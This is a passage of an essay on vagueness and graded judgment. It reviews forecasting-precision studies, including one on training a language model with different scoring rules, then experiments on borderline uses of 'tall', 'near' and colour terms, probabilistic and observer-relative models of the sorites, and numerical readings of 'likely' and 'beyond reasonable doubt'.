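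Another approach uses the outcomes to separate noise from information. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a language model to forecast news events, rewarding each copy with a different scoring rule. They used a statistical model to divide the improvement in Brier score into reduced bias, added information and reduced noise, meaning variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes. The copies trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores ended up almost equally accurate, at 0.1648 and 0.1653, but the Brier-trained copy had gained more information, while the log-trained copy had reduced its noise more. The same contrast appeared when they trained each version three times. This approach comes closer to measuring whether differences between forecasts are informative, but it does not estimate how many bins are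 useful or repeat the rounding test.

### What the tournament could not test

The tournament participants were volunteers, and the analysis included only those who made at least 25 forecasts in a year, so they may have been keener and more careful than most analysts. On average, they made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. Rounding reduced accuracy at every time horizon in the data, but none was long enough to show whether anyone can usefully distinguish 60 from 70 per cent for an event ten years away.

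The project also did not randomly assign people to answer in numbers or in words. Friedman and colleagues rounded numerical forecasts to imitate verbal ones because they had no exact way to score a phrase like "high confidence", which might mean 70 per cent to one person and 90 to another. But people may think differently when they have to give a number, in which case rounding their numbers does not reproduce what they would have said in words. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which giving numerical estimates made national security professionals more overconfident, especially those who were poor at judging probabilities.

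The 2025 survey randomly assigned some officials to use words rather than numbers, and they were clearly overconfident too. Statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68 per cent of the time. This makes it less likely that numbers were the main cause of the overconfidence, although the words have no exact values to compare with the percentages.

The tournament's organisers also required every question to be precise enough for judges to record an outcome. The study can therefore show how much a finer forecast helps when people agree on whether the event happened. On a vaguer question, such as whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit, a 70 per cent forecast would score 0.09 or 0.49, depending on whether someone counted his jacket as part of a suit.

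## What people's sorting of borderline cases shows

People disagree about whether a jacket is part of a suit, but Williamson thinks their use of the word still fixes an exact cut-off. Several groups of researchers have asked people to sort borderline cases, and the results bear on whether theorists could identify a cut-off in how people use words.

### Where people put the edges of "tall"

Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999), in *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, asked 652 Italian students about words such as "tall", "old" and "long". Those asked about height wrote down either the smallest height that makes it true to call a man tall or the greatest height that makes it false. In one round the averages were 179.6 and 164.1 centimetres, a gap of about 15 centimetres. Similar gaps appeared for an old man (76.6 and 62.3 years) and a long film (165 and 122 minutes).

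A supervaluationist would expect these gaps, because a man in the borderline region is neither definitely tall nor definitely not tall. Bonini and colleagues, including Williamson, prefer an epistemic explanation. They suggest that people treat "tall" as if it had a sharp boundary that they cannot locate, and are cautious because wrongly calling a man tall seems worse than failing to call him tall. They also asked 85 people about "at least of average height among 30-year-old Italians", which has an exact boundary that few people know. The two averages still differed, at 171.5 and 150.5 centimetres.

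Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011), in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, trace the gaps to the wording. The students had to fill in a height in centimetres to complete the claim that any man of at least that height is tall. Someone who thinks tallness starts at 170 centimetres can truthfully write 180, since every man above 180 is tall too. Serchuk and colleagues gave some Canadian students the original questions and others a version that asked only for the smallest or greatest value.

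| Word | Wording | Smallest value for "true" | Greatest value for "false" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | original | 182.5 cm | 177.3 cm | gap |
| Tall | revised | 166.9 cm | 173.5 cm | overlap |
| Old | original | 58.6 years | 52.3 years | gap |
| Old | revised | 38.7 years | 43.7 years | no significant difference |
| Long film | original | 144 minutes | 124 minutes | gap |
| Long film | revised | 99 minutes | 107 minutes | no significant difference |

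The overlap for "tall" is weak evidence that borderline men are both tall and not tall, because the answers to the revised question varied so much. The greatest heights given for "false" had a standard deviation of 68 centimetres, a spread that sensible answers would be very unlikely to produce.

Both versions also ask for an exact height, which presupposes that there is one. Some students left the question blank or wrote that it was absurd. A consistent epistemicist would leave it blank too, since on that view nobody knows the answer. The comparison with "average height" is also unreliable, because people often use that phrase loosely. If they treat it like "tall", the reason may be that they take "average height" to be vague, not that they take "tall" to be exact.

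Serchuk and colleagues conclude that almost any theory of vagueness can explain a gap, an overlap or neither. They seem right. An epistemicist can explain an overlap by saying that people were careless about a hidden line, and a supervaluationist can say that people misjudged the edges of the borderline region.

### Accepting "tall and not tall"

Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 students in Canada a picture of five men, who ranged from 5 feet 4 to 6 feet 6, and asked them to mark four statements about each man as true, false or "can't tell". They did not ask for a cutoff height. The table shows the percentage of students who gave each answer for the man of 5 feet 11.

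| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1 | 44.7 | 9.2 |
| He is not tall | 25.0 | 67.1 | 7.9 |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7 | 40.8 | 14.5 |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9 | 42.1 | 3.9 |

The last two statements are false of everyone in classical logic, but more students accepted than rejected each of them for this man. Students were also more willing to reject "he is tall" than to accept "he is not tall", which suggests that they allow that some men are neither tall nor not tall.

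An epistemicist can again say that students answered "false" out of caution, because they were unsure which side of the line the man was on. But few of them chose "can't tell", which was the safest answer. Caution should also have led them to reject "tall and not tall", which is certainly false on the epistemic view.

Alxatib and Pelletier think people switch between two readings of "tall". On the strong reading, a man is tall only if he is tall on every acceptable cut-off, and not tall only if he is tall on none. The man of 5 feet 11 meets neither condition, so people reject both "he is tall" and "he is not tall". Nobody could be "tall and not tall" on that reading, so listeners look for a sensible meaning and settle on a weaker one, that he is tall on some acceptable cut-offs and not on others, which is true of exactly the borderline cases.

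The explanation is attractive because it keeps the supervaluationist's cut-offs and doesn't require anyone to believe a real contradiction. However, it fits only some of the individual answers. Of the 34 students who accepted "tall and not tall", 11 rejected both halves, as the explanation predicts, but 19 called one half true and the other false.

Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, found a similar result with a finer scale. He showed 149 American students seven pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square, ranging from far apart to touching. Each student saw one sentence, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", and rated their agreement with it for every pair, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For 76 students, the ratings rose towards the middle of the series and then fell. Only 14 gave every pair the lowest rating, as someone who rejects every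 contradiction should.

The ratings fit degree theories less well than their average suggests. On Smith's rules, a contradiction can be at most half true, and the average rating peaked at 4.1, close to the midpoint of the scale. But students chose different pairs as the best example, which lowered that peak. Their individual highest ratings averaged 5.3, and the most common was 7. Smith could say that a rating of 7 can express agreement with a half-truth, but then it is unclear what rating would express agreement with something completely true. The ratings are even harder for Edgington to explain, because her rules make every contradiction completely false.

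Ripley tested whether the meaning of "near" shifts between the two halves of the sentence by using a shorter one, "The circle both is and isn't near the square", in which the word occurs only once. Students agreed with it just as readily, which suggests that a shift in meaning doesn't explain their agreement. Similarly, "you" in "Mona sees you, and Louie does too" must refer to the same person for both Mona and Louie, even if the speaker turns to face someone else halfway through. But "near" may keep its meaning while people apply a different standard as they consider each half.

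Epistemicists can say that the students made a mistake, but their usual account of mistakes about vague words does not predict this one. People who assume that small changes don't matter should rate each pair the same as its neighbours, and so rate every pair the same. Only 24 students did. Ripley thinks that borderline contradictions are both true and false, so he has to explain why the highest ratings did not average closer to 7.

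"It is and it isn't" is a natural way to say that something is a borderline case. Ripley doubts that this is a fixed idiom, because students responded in much the same way to four sentences with different structures, including two with "neither". Alxatib and Pelletier's account avoids his objection because it derives the borderline reading from the ordinary meanings of the words. So the students' answers are a poor reason to abandon the law of non-contradiction. But they show that people use sentences of this form to describe borderline cases, and a theory of usage has to explain that.

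### How the order of cases changes the answers

If usage contained a line between green and blue, people should switch colour names at roughly the same shade whichever end they start from. Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, tested this with coloured squares that ran from green to blue or from yellow to orange. They looked for hysteresis, in which people keep using the first colour name longer than they otherwise would.

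They found the reverse. People switched colour names early whichever colour they started with, so someone coming from green could call a middle square "blue" while someone coming from blue called the same square "green". The effect appeared both when people chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no about one. It did not appear when they matched colours, which suggests that it comes from naming rather than from how the squares look.

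In *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color*, the philosopher Diana Raffman uses order effects to argue that if ordinary colour words name colours, and their correct application varies with the order in which people see things, then colours cannot be physical or otherwise objective. But the experiments show only that what people *say* varies with the order. A suitcase feels light to someone who has just put down a heavier one, but its weight is still objective.

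An epistemicist can treat the order effect, too, as a source of error about a fixed line. A supervaluationist can say that speakers are free to go either way in the borderline region, and that the order influences which way they go. The effect gives a degree theorist reason not to measure how true "this is blue" is by the share of people who accept it, since the same square would get different degrees depending on the order.

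### Answers that change without a line in the series

Suppose a nurse gives a fixed answer for each thermometer in a series, calling number 0 fine enough and number 500 not. She must then answer differently for at least one pair of neighbours. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015) start from this point in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*. They ask how people respond to a graded series, not which responses are correct.

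If the nurse never calls a less accurate thermometer fine enough after rejecting a more accurate one, an experimenter can find the point where she switches from accepting to rejecting. He asks about the middle thermometer, then about the middle of whichever half contains the switch, and keeps halving. Nine questions are enough, because they can distinguish 512 positions and there are only 500. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov therefore see no reason to call such a boundary unknowable.

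Real people answer less consistently. A nurse who approves thermometer 55 on Monday may reject it on Friday, so the thermometer may determine only the probability that she will approve it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes models of this kind, which replace a sudden step with a smooth S-shaped curve. For example, the probability that she says "fine enough" might be 99 per cent for thermometer 30, 73 per cent for 50, 50 per cent for 55, 27 per cent for 60 and 1 per cent for 80. On such a curve, the probability can fall by no more than five percentage points from one thermometer to the next.

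Her behaviour then contains no cut-off. The probability that she approves a thermometer has to change somewhere, but it can change by a tiny amount at every step. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov compare this with a big, rusty pair of scales. It seems absurd that one more atom could make the scales tip, but not that it could make them very slightly more likely to tip. She approves thermometer 55 half the time, so an experimenter could call it the cut-off, but the experimenter would have chosen one half as the standard.

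They also argue that this picture has no counterpart to higher-order vagueness. Suppose the nurse's probability of approving thermometer 50 is itself uncertain, at 0.9 on half her shifts and 0.56 on the rest. Over a randomly chosen shift, her probability of approving it is the average, 0.73. Probabilities of probabilities always reduce to single probabilities like this, so there is no need for further levels of vagueness.

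These probabilities are not degrees of truth. If the nurse's answers on different days are independent, the chance that she approves thermometer 60 on one day and rejects 50 on another is 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7 per cent. But the statement "60 is fine enough and 50 is not" is plainly false, so 7 per cent can't be its degree of truth.

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov also argue against epistemicism. They think that where nothing in people's rules or responses settles a boundary, any choice is arbitrary and none is correct. They compare insisting on a correct boundary to insisting that a newborn already has a right name because its parents will eventually choose one. The comparison suits words that people have yet to define, but the response curve does not support it. Observers who judge by eye which of Wright's soldiers are at least 5 feet 10 would also produce a smooth curve, even though that line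 is exact. A smooth curve shows that people do not reliably track a line, which they might fail to do whether or not one exists.

### Answers that also depend on the observer

The nurse's inconsistency may have causes that an experimenter could record, such as how tired she is or which thermometer she has just seen. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern 2008) includes such causes in a formal model. A situation in the model has an objective part, such as the number of grains in a pile, and a subjective part for each observer, which can include what she perceives, the questions she has already answered and the standard she is using.

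His simplest example is a robot that tastes coffee. Its sensor counts sugar in tens of grains and can be off by up to four grains, so a cup with 16 grains may give a reading of 1 or 2. Because identical cups can give readings that differ by one, the robot reports two cups as equally sweet if their readings differ by at most one. If three cups give readings of 1, 2 and 3, it reports that the first is as sweet as the second and the second is as sweet as the third, but that the third is sweeter than the first. These reports look paradoxical, even though the readings behind them are orderly.

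Halpern treats the heap similarly, asking whether a woman who reports a heap would still report one after someone removed a single grain. If this is the first time anyone has asked her, she probably would, and he thinks people have this situation in mind when they accept the sorites premise. After thousands of questions about a shrinking pile, her state has changed, and at some point she will say no, though not necessarily at the same number of grains each time. Huang likewise argues that people do not robustly fall for sorites reasoning in ordinary sorting tasks, although borderline cases are common there.

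Halpern denies that a man's measurements alone determine whether he is thin, so he rejects the epistemicist's single line. But his model shows that a hidden line could fit the data well. Suppose "tall" begins at exactly 180 centimetres, and an observer's estimates are right to within 2 centimetres. If she calls a man tall only when her estimate guarantees it, she needs an estimate of at least 182. She will always call a man tall if he is at least 184, but she might not if he is 183, because he could look like 181 to her. Between 180 and 184 her reports vary from one occasion to the next, as they would if there were no line.

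Halpern's model allows the observer's state to include her own cut-off for "tall" or "red". This explains why different people give different answers, but it only moves the cut-off from the language to the observer's mind, and leaves open what makes it 180 cm and not 179.9.

Tzouvaras (2026), in *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*, also makes truth relative to an observer and a time, but places the change at moments when the observer is not looking. Nobody can watch a man's hair thin without interruption. In Tzouvaras's model, an observer who sees him at two consecutive moments gives the same verdict both times, so her verdict can change from "not bald" to "bald" only across a gap in her watching. This is plausible for hair, which thins over years. It is less convincing when a questioner shows her every thermometer in turn and demands an answer each time. Tzouvaras could say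 that her attention lapses between questions, but the claim that every switch happens during a lapse is hard to test unless we can detect the lapses independently.

### Numbers for "likely" and "beyond reasonable doubt"

People also differ in how they interpret the words used to grade evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses "likely" for probabilities above 66 per cent and "very likely" for those above 90. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to read sentences from its reports and say what probabilities the words conveyed. Their answers were generally too close to 50 per cent and varied a good deal from person to person. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words.

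A reader who took "very likely" to mean 75 per cent had misunderstood the report, because the panel had stated its own definition, but she had not necessarily misunderstood English. Her answer is evidence about the phrase's ordinary meaning, which the panel replaced with a more exact one, much as Carnap recommended.

Courts have no official figure for "beyond reasonable doubt". In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), the American judge Jack Weinstein published a survey of the judges in his district. Those who put a number on the standard chose figures from 76 to 95 per cent. The judges at the two extremes would disagree about whether to convict a defendant whom both thought 85 per cent likely to be guilty. By the rule that set the milk drinker's threshold, 76 per cent is right if convicting an innocent person is about three times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and 95 per cent is right if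 it is 19 times as bad.

An epistemicist can say that at most one of these judges has the standard exactly right. A supervaluationist can hold that the law leaves the matter open over some of that range, and someone who thinks purposes set the line, that the judges weigh the two errors differently. The survey does not favour any of these explanations. Few judges who answered "85" would acquit a defendant because the evidence fell one point short, so asking them for a single figure, like asking students for the smallest height of a tall man, produces a sharper cutoff than most of them would apply.
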